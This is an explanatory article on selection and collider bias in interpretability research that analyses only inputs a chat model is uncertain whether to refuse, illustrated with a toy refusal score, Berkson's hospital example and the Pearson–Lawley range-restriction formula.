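# Selection bias from analysing only the inputs a model is unsure about

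## Why would anyone study only ambiguous inputs, and what could go wrong?

Selection bias arises when the cases a researcher analyses differ systematically from the cases the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. It can affect interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. To learn which internal features drive a model's decisions, some researchers analyse only the inputs on which the model is close to undecided. They have good reasons for this, but the features under study help determine which inputs those are. Statisticians have known since the 1940s that selecting cases by a shared effect of several causes can create relationships that don't exist outside the selected sample. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from epidemiology and statistics, and few people have measured it inside a language model.

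### Inferring what a model relies on

A *feature*, written X, is any measurable property of an input or of the model's internal state. A person could check some features by reading the input, such as whether a request names a weapon. Others come from activations, the long lists of numbers that the layers of a neural network compute for each input. For example, a feature may be how far one of these lists points in a given direction.

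Take a chat model that either answers a request or refuses it, and suppose that it refuses when a weighted sum of features passes a threshold:

S = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + b

Here X₁ is how plainly the request names a weapon, X₂ is how plainly it asks for instructions, the dots stand for everything else that counts (a stated purpose, a mention of a victim), and b is a constant. S is the *decision score*, the continuous quantity that the model compares with its threshold. We let S be the log-odds of refusing, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of refusing and the probability of answering. The threshold is then zero, where the model refuses half the time. At S = 1 it refuses 73% of the time, and at S = 3 about 95%. Suppose also that the two named features are unrelated across all requests. Many people ask for instructions for baking bread, for example, and many mention swords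 without asking how to make one. Real models are more complicated, and researchers aren't given the weights. The toy model is useful because the reader knows the right answer in advance and can see when a method gets it wrong.

The researcher, who does not know the weights, looks at *decision covariation*, the statistical association between a feature and the model's decision across inputs or samples. In the simplest version, the researcher collects many requests, records the feature and the decision for each, and subtracts the feature's average among answered requests from its average among refused ones. A large gap suggests that the model relies on the feature. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses a typical method. It takes 450 harmful prompts from one dataset and 450 harmless prompts from another, records the model's activations at the last token of each, subtracts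 the harmless average from the harmful one, and scales the result to unit length to get a "refusal direction". This compares harmful requests with harmless ones rather than refused requests with answered ones, but the two labels nearly coincide on clear cases.

Some researchers study only clear cases. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It compares how often each feature fires on harmful prompts that the model correctly refused and on benign prompts that it correctly answered. It excludes successful jailbreaks and needless refusals, on the grounds that the model is already behaving anomalously in those cases. That is reasonable, but researchers who filter for ambiguous inputs take the opposite view.

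### The case for close calls

*Ambiguous inputs* are those on which the model is about equally likely to make either decision. To select them, the researcher keeps the requests whose score S falls in a *band* around the threshold, say from −1 to 1. With S as log-odds, the model refuses each request in this band between 27% and 73% of the time.

One reason to study only ambiguous inputs is that the model's decisions vary most on them, so there is more variation to explain. A yes-or-no decision with probability p has variance p(1−p), which is greatest, at 0.25, when p is one half. At a score of 5, the model refuses 99.3% of the time and the variance is under 0.007, about a thirty-eighth of the maximum (these figures come from the toy score, not from an experiment). A researcher who sent the model such a request a hundred times would expect less than one answer on average, and could learn almost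 nothing about what separates answers from refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) faced this problem in practice. It based its analysis on a direction for harm instead of one for refusal, because most of the models refused so often in conversation that the data could not yield a reliable refusal direction.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) selected its prompts for the same reason. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the study aimed to find which sentence of that chain determines whether the model refuses. It cut the chain after each sentence, had the model continue ten times from that point, and measured how the outcome changed. This method can't identify a decisive sentence if the model refuses the prompt whatever it has written. The study therefore kept "high-variance" prompts, whose outcome scores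 had a standard deviation of at least 0.43 across samples but an average standard deviation of at most 0.03 once the chain of thought was fixed. If the outcome were a yes or no, a standard deviation of at least 0.43 would mean a refusal probability between roughly a quarter and three quarters.

The variance argument proves less than it appears to. A dataset of 450 requests that the model always refuses and 450 that it always answers also has a decision variance of 0.25, the highest possible, but all of that variance is between requests. The argument therefore supports choosing ambiguous inputs only for studying why the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same request. Clear cases provide plenty of variation for studying why it refuses some requests and answers others.

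The better argument for the filter is that clear inputs differ in too many ways at once. A request for a pipe bomb and a request for a pancake recipe differ in topic, vocabulary, tone, length and probably the website they were taken from. Any feature that registers one of these differences will track the decision on clear inputs, even if it is idle, meaning that the model doesn't use it to decide. For example, a feature that detects words for metal parts could have zero weight in the score and still separate refused from answered requests almost perfectly, if the refused requests are about bombs and the answered ones are about recipes. *CRaFT* (2026) gives this reason for selecting harmful prompts where the model gives substantial probability to both refusal and compliance. The selection is meant to prevent recurring topics and wording from being mistaken for causes of refusal.

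Even features that do matter are hard to tell apart on clear inputs. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) extracted one direction for judging a request harmful and another for refusing it. Pushing the activations for harmless instructions along either direction made Llama 3 refuse them, which on its own could suggest that the two directions are the same. Yet on Qwen2 and Llama 2 the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did, and steering along the two directions had opposite effects in a prompting task constructed for the study. Ordinary data rarely separate the two. In the cases where *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* could estimate both directions, their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two directions line up, was between 0.76 and 0.97 of its ceiling. One would hope to find requests near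 the threshold where the model detects some harm but may or may not refuse.

Ambiguous inputs are also the only ones where a small intervention can change the model's decision. Interpretability researchers like to confirm a suspicion by intervening, for instance by dampening a feature and checking whether the decision changes. In the toy model, raising the score by 1 takes a request at the threshold from 50% refusal to 73%, but the same increase at a score of 5 raises the refusal rate by less than half a percentage point. Large interventions may push the network into states that it never enters by itself, where its behaviour is not a reliable guide to how it normally works.

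So the filter answers genuine complaints. Whether it answers them without creating a new one depends on what exactly it holds fixed.

### Berkson's hospital

The complaint about topic is that it is a *confounder*, or common cause. It affects both the idle feature and the decision, so the two move together although neither acts on the other. The textbook remedy is to hold the common cause fixed by comparing requests on the same topic. The band instead holds the score nearly fixed, and the score is a common *effect* of the features. A variable that two or more others influence is called a *collider* because their arrows collide there in a causal diagram. Hardt and Recht (2021) explain in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* that controlling for a confounder removes a misleading association, while controlling for a collider creates one.

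The classic example comes from Berkson (1946), *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, which examines the search for links between diseases in hospital records. A hypothetical investigator wants to know whether cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, contributes to diabetes. The investigator compares the rate of cholecystitis among a hospital's diabetics with the rate in a control group, the hospital's patients with refractive errors of the eye. Kraus, in *The Use of Hospital Data* (1954), explains that these rates can differ even when the diseases are unrelated in the population, because a person with two diseases has two separate chances of ending up in hospital.

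Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of people have cholecystitis, regardless of their other conditions. Over some period, cholecystitis puts 20% of the people who have it in hospital, diabetes 5% and refractive errors 20%, each independently of the others. For simplicity, nobody has both diabetes and a refractive error. Of 10,000 diabetics, 1,000 also have cholecystitis, and 24% of these (1 − 0.95 × 0.80), or 240 people, are in hospital. Of the other 9,000, 5%, or 450 people, are in hospital. So 240 of the 690 diabetics in hospital, or 35%, have cholecystitis. The same calculation for 10,000 people with refractive errors gives 360 out of 2,160, or 17%. An investigator who studies only hospital patients finds cholecystitis twice as common among the diabetics and reports a link, even though the rate in the population is 10% in both groups.

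The false association in the hospital example can be positive or negative, although many accounts describe it as negative. In Hardt and Recht's version, either of two diseases is enough for admission, so finding one in a patient makes the other less likely. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule for two causes of selection. If together they raise the chance of selection by more than the product of their separate effects, they become positively associated in the sample. If they raise it by less, the association is negative, and if by exactly the product, there is none. Selection distorts only the traits that affect admission or are associated with others that do. Kraus worked through a population in which 60% of people smoke and smoking has no connection with lung cancer. If smoking by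 itself sends nobody to hospital, 300 of the 500 lung cancer patients there smoke, as do 2,997 of the 4,995 controls, which is 60% of each group.

Researchers long argued about how much this matters in actual hospitals. Snoep, Morabia and colleagues (2014), in *A structural approach to Berkson's fallacy*, trace the debates in which the effect came to be called Berkson's fallacy, Berkson's bias and Berkson's paradox. More than thirty years after the original paper, Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues wrote in *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias* (1978) that nobody had backed its importance with data, so they looked for evidence in household surveys. The logic was never in much doubt, but the size of the bias in a given study was, and the same is true for neural networks.

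Stripped of its control group, the hospital example has this causal diagram, in which a box marks the variable that decides who enters the analysis:

```
cholecystitis  ──►  ┌──────────┐  ◄──  diabetes
                    │ admitted │
                    └──────────┘
```

Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) use the box convention throughout *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*. In their example, a gene variant and smoking are independent causes of heart disease. Among people with heart disease, those who lack the variant are more likely to smoke, since something else must have made them ill. They then add an arrow from heart disease to a diuretic that doctors prescribe for it. They point out that looking only at people who take the diuretic has the same kind of effect, because taking it is a consequence of heart disease, the collider.

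That extended diagram is the one that fits the refusal example:

```
names a weapon  ──►  decision score S  ◄──  asks for instructions
                            │
                            ▼
                    ┌───────────────┐
                    │ S in the band │
                    └───────────────┘
```

The two features feed the score, the score determines whether a request lies in the band, and the researcher analyses only requests in the band. Unlike the hospital, the band excludes requests at both ends, those with too much pushing towards refusal as well as those with too little. The diagram assumes that the researcher picks requests by the score itself or by the model's observed behaviour. It does not cover picking them by how ambiguous they look from outside, as neuroscientists do when they choose a stimulus. Collecting more borderline requests makes the estimate more precise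 but does not remove the bias. As Hernán and colleagues note, associations due to chance shrink as the sample grows, but associations due to structure do not.

### Three separate harms

The most direct harm shown by the diagram is *false dependence between features*. If a request in the band names a weapon very plainly, something else must be lowering its score, possibly that it does not ask for instructions. Inside the band, therefore, the two features tend to trade off, by an amount that depends on their weights and the band's width. A researcher who saw only the kept requests might conclude that the model's weapon detector suppresses its instruction detector, and look for a mechanism that does not exist. *W as the Edge of a Wedge* (Price, 2024), a quantum physics paper that needs the same distinction, gives a good test for such cases, using the example of a college that admits students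 for either athletic or academic excellence. The two talents are strongly opposed among its students, but a track star with poor grades would not have had better grades if she had been slower; she would not have been admitted. Similarly, removing the weapon from a borderline request does not make it ask for instructions, but lowers its score, so the request may drop out of the band.

Selection can also produce a *distorted link between a feature and the decision*, which is worse for most researchers because this link is what they set out to measure. The score is a collider for any two features that influence it, but it also lies on the path by which each feature affects the decision. Hardt and Recht call such a variable a *mediator*, and controlling for it removes part of the influence that runs through it. Within a band where the score barely varies, a feature's effect on the decision is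 therefore hard to see. The false dependence among features can also make one feature appear to have another's influence, with the opposite sign. Griffith and colleagues note that associations can appear where there were none, weaken, strengthen or reverse, and they describe a reversal from the pandemic. Among users of a symptom-tracking app, people on ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, were twice as likely to report a COVID-19 infection based on symptoms. Among only those users who had taken a test, the drug appeared mildly protective. Griffith and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in how the two samples were selected.

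The remaining harm, *missing features*, can occur without a collider. Suppose that the model gives so much weight to the mention of a nerve agent that any request with one scores 8 or more, which puts it outside the band. Because the feature is absent from every kept request, the analysis cannot detect it, although it may be the model's most dependable cause of refusal. The findings can still be correct for the kept requests, and the mistake is to apply them to all requests. Griffith and colleagues draw a similar line between selection that only limits how far a result generalises and collider bias, which can spoil causal conclusions even about the sample itself. The distinction matters in practice because a researcher may be able to correct a distorted association using the kept requests, but cannot use them to estimate the effect of a feature that never occurs in them.

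## Why do unrelated features become correlated among ambiguous inputs?

The false dependence between features is easiest to see when each feature is either present or absent. Suppose that half of all requests name a weapon, half ask for instructions, and the two features are independent. Each feature adds 4 to the score, and the constant b is −4.5. A request then scores −4.5 with neither feature, −0.5 with one and 3.5 with both, and the model refuses 1%, 38% and 97% of the time, respectively. Only the requests with exactly one feature have scores in the band from −1 to 1.

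Every request in the band either names a weapon or asks for instructions, but not both, so the correlation between the two features is −1, although it is 0 across all requests. The correlation can also be positive if the second feature counts against refusal. Suppose that feature is a statement that the request is for a novel, with a weight of −4, and b is 0.5. A request that only names a weapon then scores 4.5, one that only mentions a novel scores −3.5, and requests with both features or neither score 0.5. The band keeps only the requests with both or neither, so the correlation within it is +1.

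These two cases illustrate a *sign rule*. Features that push the decision the same way become negatively correlated in the band, and features that push it opposite ways become positively correlated. An input stays near the threshold only if the pushes on it roughly cancel, so when one feature pushes harder, others pushing the same way tend to push less and those pushing the opposite way tend to push more.

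### How large the correlation is

Many features vary by degree, and many of them share a decision, so correlations of exactly −1 and +1 are extreme cases. The size of the effect is easiest to derive for features that are independent and normally distributed, meaning that each follows the bell curve. Rescale each of them to have mean 0 and variance 1, and leave out the constant, so that S = Σ wᵢXᵢ. The variance of S is the sum of the squared weights, written |w|². The covariance of Xᵢ with S is wᵢ, because the other features contribute nothing to it. The best straight-line prediction of Xᵢ from the score is therefore (wᵢ/|w|²)S, and each feature splits into that prediction and a remainder:

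Xᵢ = (wᵢ/|w|²) S + Rᵢ

The remainder Rᵢ is uncorrelated with S. For normal variables, this makes it independent of S, so filtering on S alone doesn't change the distribution of the remainders.

The predicted parts of two features, Xᵢ and Xⱼ, both depend on S, so their covariance across all inputs is wᵢwⱼ/|w|². The features themselves are independent, so their covariance is zero. The remainders must therefore have a covariance of −wᵢwⱼ/|w|², which cancels that of the predicted parts.

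The filter disturbs this balance. Let *k*, the *variance ratio*, be the variance of the score among the kept inputs divided by its variance among all inputs. The covariance of the predicted parts shrinks to k times its old value, while that of the remainders stays the same. Adding the two gives

cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ among kept inputs) = −(1 − k) wᵢwⱼ/|w|²

The sign rule follows because the result is negative when wᵢ and wⱼ have the same sign and positive when their signs differ. The effect is close to full strength when the band is very narrow (k near 0) and disappears when the band keeps every input (k = 1).

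The band's position affects the correlation only through k, and it hardly changes k when the band is narrow. Moving the band changes each feature's average among the kept inputs, but covariance measures departures from that average. For example, if a band is half a standard deviation wide, k is about 0.021 at the centre of the score distribution and about 0.020 two standard deviations higher. With two equally weighted features, the correlation is −0.96 in both places, although each feature's average is about 1.4 standard deviations higher in the second. The effect therefore still occurs when the model's threshold is far from its typical score.

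To turn the covariance into a correlation, divide by the features' variances among the kept inputs. The filter reduces the variance of Xᵢ from 1 to 1 − (1 − k)wᵢ²/|w|². If d features have weights of equal size and the same sign, every pair has a correlation of

−(1 − k)/(d − 1 + k)

For a band that reaches c standard deviations either side of the mean score, k = 1 − 2cφ(c)/(2Φ(c) − 1), where φ(c) is the height of the standard normal curve at c and 2Φ(c) − 1 is the share of inputs inside the band. If the scores of all requests had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, the band from −1 to 1 would have c = 0.25. The height would then be 0.387 and the share 0.197, so k would be 0.021. Manjunath and Wilhelm (2012), in *Moments Calculation For the Doubly Truncated Multivariate Normal Density*, derive the means and covariances for cuts at any two points, including when several variables are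 cut at once.

The table below applies these formulas to a normally distributed score. Its entries are calculations, not measurements on a model.

| Inputs kept | Share kept | k | 2 features | 10 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.25 standard deviations of the mean | 20% | 0.021 | −0.96 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Middle half | 50% | 0.14 | −0.75 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Within 1 standard deviation of the mean | 68% | 0.29 | −0.55 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
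| Upper half | 50% | 0.36 | −0.47 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Outer half (both ends) | 50% | 1.86 | +0.30 | +0.08 | +0.01 |

Keeping only the upper half of the scores is the kind of selection that most textbook examples describe, such as a college that admits applicants above some standard. It resembles studying only the requests that a model refuses. The effect is smaller than when keeping the middle half, because the upper half still contains a wide range of scores. *Instrumental Variables with Treatment-Induced Selection* (2020) gives a lemma for such one-sided cuts, credited to Tallis, in which the covariance between two variables falls by a multiple of the product of their covariances with the quantity used for selection. Keeping the middle half has the same kind of effect, with a larger multiple. Two features have a correlation of −0.75 in the middle half of the inputs, compared with −0.47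 in the upper half.

The last row describes a researcher who keeps only the clear cases. Scores vary more among these inputs than among all inputs, so k is greater than 1 and the correlation's sign reverses. Two features that push towards refusal become positively correlated, because clear refusals tend to have both and clear answers tend to have neither. Restricting a study to clear cases therefore still biases it, though less in this example.

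### When few features carry the decision

The number of features affects the result more than the width of the band does. With two features, one must cancel almost everything the other adds to the score. With a hundred, that cancellation is spread across the other ninety-nine, so any single pair is only weakly correlated. A correlation of −0.01 is too small to matter for most purposes. With 900 kept requests, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.03, so −0.01 would be well within the noise, while −0.11 would stand out.

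Even a model with thousands of features can show strong correlations among ambiguous inputs, because the effect depends on how much of the score's variance each feature supplies. For independent features, that share is wᵢ²/|w|². If two features supply 45% each and a thousand others share the last 10%, the quarter-standard-deviation band gives the two large ones a correlation of −0.79. If the two supply 10% each, the correlation is −0.11, exactly as it would be among ten equal features. The effect is therefore large when a few features supply most of the variance, and negligible for pairs of features that each supply 1% or less.

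The correlation also depends on how a researcher defines the features. In the earlier example of a hundred equal features, each pair has a correlation of −0.01. If we divide those features into two groups of fifty, the group totals have a correlation of −0.96, because the two totals now make up the whole score. A researcher who pools many fine features into a "harm" measure and an "instructions" measure therefore finds a strong opposition that may not be noticeable among the individual features. A direction in activation space may well be a pooled measure of this kind.

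### Features that were already correlated

Real features are seldom independent. Requests that name weapons also tend to use words for metal parts, for example. The derivation above still works if the covariance across all inputs is not zero, and it leads to a more general formula:

cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ among kept inputs) = cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) − (1 − k) cov(Xᵢ, S) cov(Xⱼ, S)/var(S)

The covariances and the variance on the right are computed over all inputs. This is the *Pearson–Lawley formula*, here for selection on a single variable. Karl Pearson found it at the start of the twentieth century, when he asked how selecting on some traits of a population alters the others. *Note on Selection from a Multivariate Normal Population* (Aitken, 1934) derives it compactly using matrices. In its three-variable example, all the variables start with variance 1, and selection gives the first a new mean h and a new variance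 s². The covariance of the other two becomes r₂₃ − r₁₂r₁₃(1 − s²), where the r's are the original correlations. The new mean h does not appear, so the covariance again does not depend on the position of the band. Aitken also points out that setting s to 0 gives the partial correlation problem, in which the first variable is held fixed. Selecting an extremely narrow band therefore has the same effect as statistically controlling for the decision score.

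In an example from Manjunath and Wilhelm, restricting the first of three variables to values between −1 and 0.5 reduces its variance from 1.1 to 0.174. The second variable has a covariance of 1.2 with the first, so its variance also falls, from 2 to 0.898. The third is uncorrelated with the first, so its variance stays at 3 and its covariance with the second stays at −0.8. The correlation between the second and third strengthens from −0.33 to −0.49, but only because the second now varies less. If the second and third had started with zero covariance, it would have stayed zero.

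The general formula uses each feature's covariance with the score instead of its weight, so the filter can affect a feature that the model doesn't use. Let the score S be the sum of weapon naming and asking for instructions, which are independent and have equal weights. Add a feature for metal-part words, with zero weight and a correlation of 0.6 with weapon naming. This feature is uncorrelated with asking for instructions across all requests, but their correlation is −0.45 in the quarter-standard-deviation band. A request full of metal-part words probably names a weapon, so it is likely to be in the band only if it doesn't ask for instructions.

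The filter can also reverse a real correlation. If naming a weapon and asking for instructions had a correlation of 0.3 across all requests, their correlation among the requests kept by the same band would be −0.93. For large numbers of features, the R function *correct_matrix_mvrr* from psychmeta applies the formula to a whole covariance matrix.

The formula can hold even when features aren't normally distributed, if they meet two conditions that Lawley established in 1943 and Jackson and Ree (1992) state in *On the Effect of Range Restriction on Correlation Coefficient Estimation*. The average of each feature must change linearly with the selection variable, and the features' variances and covariances must stay the same at every value of that variable. Normality guarantees both conditions. If the selection used several variables, the formula must include all of them. For example, a researcher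 who keeps requests by score and then by length needs the version for two selection variables.

Aitken (1936), in *A further note on multivariate selection*, went further and claimed that the formula holds for any population. The two features from the start of this section are a counterexample. Each is present in half of all requests, independently of the other. If a researcher keeps every request that has at least one of them, the formula predicts a correlation of −0.38, but the true value is −0.5. Lawley's first condition holds, because the average of each feature follows a straight line as the number of features present rises from zero to two. The second condition fails, because a total of zero or two determines both features, while a total of one leaves open which of them is present.

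Tests on real data suggest that mild departures do limited harm until the selection becomes strict. In *Explanations for Accuracy of the General Multivariate Formulas*, Held and Foley selected from 147,288 US Navy applicants using a composite test score at nine levels of strictness. They then used the formula in reverse to recover correlations known from the full group. When the composite had a slight negative skew of −0.28, the version for a single selection variable overestimated the correlation, and the error grew as selection became stricter. When the skew was only 0.05, that version was about as accurate as the more elaborate ones as long as at least 30% of the applicants remained. The error sizes don't carry over to ambiguous inputs, because the study selected from the top of a distribution rather than a band in the middle. Still, a narrow band often keeps less than 30% of inputs, and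 activations can be far more skewed than test scores. The formula is therefore better for judging whether an effect will be near −0.9 or near −0.01 than for predicting it to two decimal places.

### Filters that leave features independent

A filter can depend on several features and still create no correlation, provided the chance of keeping an input is a product of factors that each involve only one feature. If X₁ and X₂ are independent, their joint distribution is already a product, and multiplying it by g(X₁)h(X₂) leaves it a product. The features may become more or less common among the kept inputs, but they remain independent. Armen and Evans (2018) describe the general case in *Towards Characterising Bayesian Network Models Under Selection*. A distribution under selection is still a product of functions, but each selection variable contributes a function of all its direct causes together,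 which makes those causes dependent on one another unless the function splits into separate factors.

Suppose a researcher has too many requests and thins them out with two separate rules. The first keeps every request that names a weapon and one in ten of the others. The second discards half of the remaining requests that ask for instructions. The chance of being kept is 50% for a request with both features, 100% for one that only names a weapon, 5% for one that only asks for instructions, and 10% for one with neither. The sample is now heavily skewed towards weapons, but the two features are as unrelated as before.

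The band doesn't split up like this, because whether it keeps a request that names a weapon depends on what else the request contains. But not every filter based on the score creates correlations. Suppose that scores have an upper limit and that the researcher keeps each request with a probability proportional to e^S. Since S is a sum, e^S is a product of one factor for each feature, so independent features stay independent. The variance ratio gives the same result for normally distributed features. Ignoring the upper limit, weighting by e^S changes the average score but not the variance, so k = 1 and the formula gives zero. Correlations arise when the filter favours the middle of the range over its ends, or the ends over the middle.

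### The exact result for yes-or-no features

For features that are present or absent, there is no need to rely on Lawley's conditions. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2018), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, prove an exact formula for two independent causes of selection. Write p₀₀ for the chance of keeping an input with neither feature, p₁₀ and p₀₁ for inputs with only the first or only the second, and p₁₁ for inputs with both. If the features have frequencies a and b among all inputs and the filter keeps a share P of the inputs overall, then

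cov(among kept inputs) = a(1 − a) b(1 − b) (p₀₀p₁₁ − p₁₀p₀₁)/P²

Everything outside the last bracket is positive, so the covariance has the same sign as p₀₀p₁₁ − p₁₀p₀₁. That difference is zero when each feature multiplies the chance of selection by a factor that doesn't depend on the other feature. This is the factorisation rule again, and it agrees with the rule Griffith and colleagues gave for two causes of selection. In the opening example, p₁₀ and p₀₁ are 1 and p₀₀ and p₁₁ are 0, so the covariance is −0.25. Each feature has a variance of 0.25, so the correlation is −1.

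Nguyen and colleagues apply the result to two of Berkson's hospital examples. Both start from the same population of ten million, in which diabetes and gallbladder inflammation are unrelated, and in both, each disease raises the chance of entering the hospital sample. They measure the link by the odds ratio, which is the odds of having one disease among people who have the other, divided by the odds among people who don't. An odds ratio of 1 means no link. It is 1.50 in one hospital sample and 0.31 in the other. Knowing whether each disease raises or lowers the chance of selection is therefore not enough to tell the sign of the bias when selection is one-sided and partly random.

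The sign of the correlation is easier to predict with a band. If two features have weights of the same sign, the scores of inputs with exactly one of them lie between the score for neither and the score for both. A band is an interval, so if it contains the two outer scores, it must also contain the two inner ones. So whenever p₀₀p₁₁ is 1, p₁₀p₀₁ is also 1, and p₀₀p₁₁ − p₁₀p₀₁ can't be positive. When other features also affect the score, these two alone no longer determine whether an input falls in the band, but the same inequality holds if the other features' total contribution is independent of these two and normally distributed.

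The sign rule can fail if one of the other features has a very large weight. Suppose two features have weights of 4, a third has a weight of −8, and b is 0. Of the eight possible combinations, only those with no features or all three score 0, and the rest are at least 4 from the threshold. A narrow band keeps just these two combinations, so the first two features have a correlation of +1 even though they push the score the same way. The third feature has split the scores into two clusters, and Lawley's conditions no longer hold. The sign pattern can therefore mislead when used as a test for selection bias.

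Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the bias can have one sign among the selected inputs and the opposite sign among the discarded ones. This happens when a feature makes selection more likely if the other feature is absent but less likely if it is present. A narrow band often has this effect, because one feature can move a request into the band and a second can move it out the other side. In the opening example, the discarded requests have both features or neither, so the two features have a correlation of +1 among them.

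### Sparse features

The features that sparse autoencoders extract are zero on most inputs, so their activations are far from bell-shaped. Their averages and spreads may not follow Lawley's conditions as the score changes. If we count a feature as present whenever it is active, the formula for yes-or-no features is a better guide.

Suppose that each of two features adds 4 to the score and everything else adds a normally distributed amount with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2. The band then keeps 6% of inputs with neither feature, 38% of inputs with exactly one, and 6% of inputs with both. The correlation between the features in the band is −0.73 if each is active on half of all inputs, but only −0.06 if each is active on 1%. A researcher looking through a table of correlations would probably overlook a value of −0.06.

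The dependence is equally strong in both cases when measured by the odds ratio, but the correlation coefficient barely shows it when both features are rare. Almost every input then has neither feature, and the inputs that reveal the dependence are too few to move the coefficient much. Nguyen and colleagues show that the odds ratio among selected inputs depends only on the four chances of selection, not on how common the features are. Here it is 0.025 in both cases. When each feature is active on 1% of inputs, the second is active on 6% of the kept inputs that lack the first, but on only 0.16% of those that have it. Across all inputs, both figures would be 1%.

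The correlation also depends on the position of the band. If we move the same band down to a score of −4, the typical score of an input with neither feature, it keeps 38% of those inputs, 6% of the inputs with one feature and about 0.02% of the inputs with both. When each feature occurs in 1% of inputs, this shrinks the correlation from −0.06 to −0.002. If the features were normally distributed, moving the band would barely change the correlation.

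Active features also vary in strength, and their strengths can trade off in the band as those of ordinary graded features do, but only on inputs where both features are active. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs and they are independent, both are active on one input in 10,000 overall and about one in 11,000 in the original band. A sample of 900 ambiguous requests would therefore probably contain no such inputs.

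## What happens to a feature's measured link with the decision?

The correlations that a band creates between features matter mainly because the band usually also changes each feature's measured link with the decision. Cutting a sample to a narrow range of one variable weakens that variable's correlations with others, which is called *range restriction*. In an example from the textbook chapter *Direct Selection*, scores on two American college entrance tests, the SAT and the ACT, have a correlation of 0.66 in the full group but 0.43 among students who scored above 1200 on the SAT.

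A band around the threshold can be much harsher. With two equally weighted features, each has a correlation of 0.71 with the decision score across all inputs, but only 0.14 in the band from −1 to 1. (Figures without a named source are calculations from the toy model. Unless stated otherwise, they take the features as independent and normally distributed, and give the score a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4.)

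A weaker correlation isn't necessarily wrong, but the researcher may want to know a feature's weight, which is how much the log-odds of refusal rise when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The researcher can estimate the weights from ambiguous inputs if they have measured everything that affects the score.

### When every relevant feature is measured

Suppose the researcher records all the features in the score and fits them together with logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome as a weighted sum. The score depends only on these features, so once they are known, whether a request falls in the band gives no further information about whether the model will refuse it. The regression's estimates therefore converge on the true weights as the sample grows.

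Machine learning researchers call this situation *covariate shift*, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes doesn't. The standard way to fit a logistic regression is maximum likelihood, which chooses the coefficients that make the observed decisions most probable. A model is well specified if some choice of coefficients reproduces the true relation exactly. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) credits Shimodaira with showing in 2000 that, for such models, no reweighting of the inputs improves on maximum likelihood in large samples.

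If no choice of weights lets the regression match the model's decisions on all inputs, the fit may be misleading outside the band of uncertain inputs. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) warns that an uncorrected fit can then differ drastically from the best fit for the target population. Suppose the model adds an extra push towards refusal when a request both names a weapon and asks for instructions. Few such requests fall in the band, so a regression without a term for the combination may fit the kept requests well and still underestimate refusals elsewhere.

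Keeping only the inputs in the band makes even a well-specified fit less precise. In a linear model with constant noise, the variance of an estimated slope is the noise variance divided by the product of the number of inputs and the variance of the predictor. If the predictor is the score, restricting it to the band multiplies its variance by k, so the variance of the estimated slope is multiplied by 1/k for the same number of inputs. With k at 0.021, the researcher needs about 48 times as many inputs for the same precision. Only the score direction is affected, because the filter leaves the variance of the remainders Rᵢ unchanged.

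The loss is smaller for yes-or-no decisions, because clear cases carry little information about them anyway. With two equally weighted features, the band from −1 to 1 holds about 20% of requests. It holds only 6% of the statistical information about the overall size of the weights, but half of the information about the difference between them. So if the analysis includes everything relevant, studying ambiguous requests is an efficient way to find out whether naming a weapon counts for more than asking for instructions.

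### Ranking features one at a time

Many studies examine features one at a time, by comparing each feature's average in refused and answered requests. Let D be 1 when the model refuses and 0 when it answers. As shown earlier, each feature is (wᵢ/|w|²)S plus a remainder that is independent of the score. If the decision depends on the features only through the score, the remainder is unrelated to both the decision and the filter, so

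cov(Xᵢ, D among kept inputs) = (wᵢ/|w|²) cov(S, D among kept inputs)

The last term is the same for every feature. Narrowing the band therefore shrinks all the covariances by the same factor and does not change their ranking. If the decision were a linear function of the score, that factor would be k.

If the scores are log-odds and the band runs from −1 to 1, the factor is about 0.054. So for two equally weighted features, the gap between each feature's average in refused and answered requests falls from 1.03 standard deviations to 0.056. With 450 refused and 450 answered requests, the standard error of that gap is about 0.048. The true ranking of the features is unchanged, but it may well not show up in a sample of this size.

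Idle features also keep their place in the ranking. The feature for metal-part words has zero weight and a correlation of 0.6 with naming a weapon. Its covariance with the decision is 60% of the weapon feature's, both across all requests and within the band. Under these assumptions, the filter doesn't fix the problem it was meant to solve, that idle features correlate with the decision. It may work better when the confounding comes from separate clusters of inputs that the band excludes, such as bomb and recipe requests. Fitting all the features together gives the metal-part feature a weight of zero with or without the filter.

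The features can keep their ranking even if they aren't normally distributed. In *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989), Li and Duan study outcomes that depend on several features only through a weighted sum, where the curve linking the sum to the outcome is unknown. They show that a broad class of regressions recovers the weights up to a common multiplier, even if the researcher assumes the wrong curve. The main condition is that the average of any linear combination of the features, given the weighted sum, is a linear function of that sum. Normal distributions and all other elliptically symmetric distributions satisfy this. Selecting only inputs whose scores fall within a band doesn't break the condition, because it leaves each feature's average at a given score unchanged.

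Econometricians found versions of this condition earlier. *Consistent Estimation of Scaled Coefficients* (Stoker, 1984) credits one version to Ruud, who called such conditions "too restrictive to be generally applicable". When the condition fails, a linear regression may not recover even the ratios between the weights. *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* (Duan and Li, 1991) derives a limit on the resulting error.

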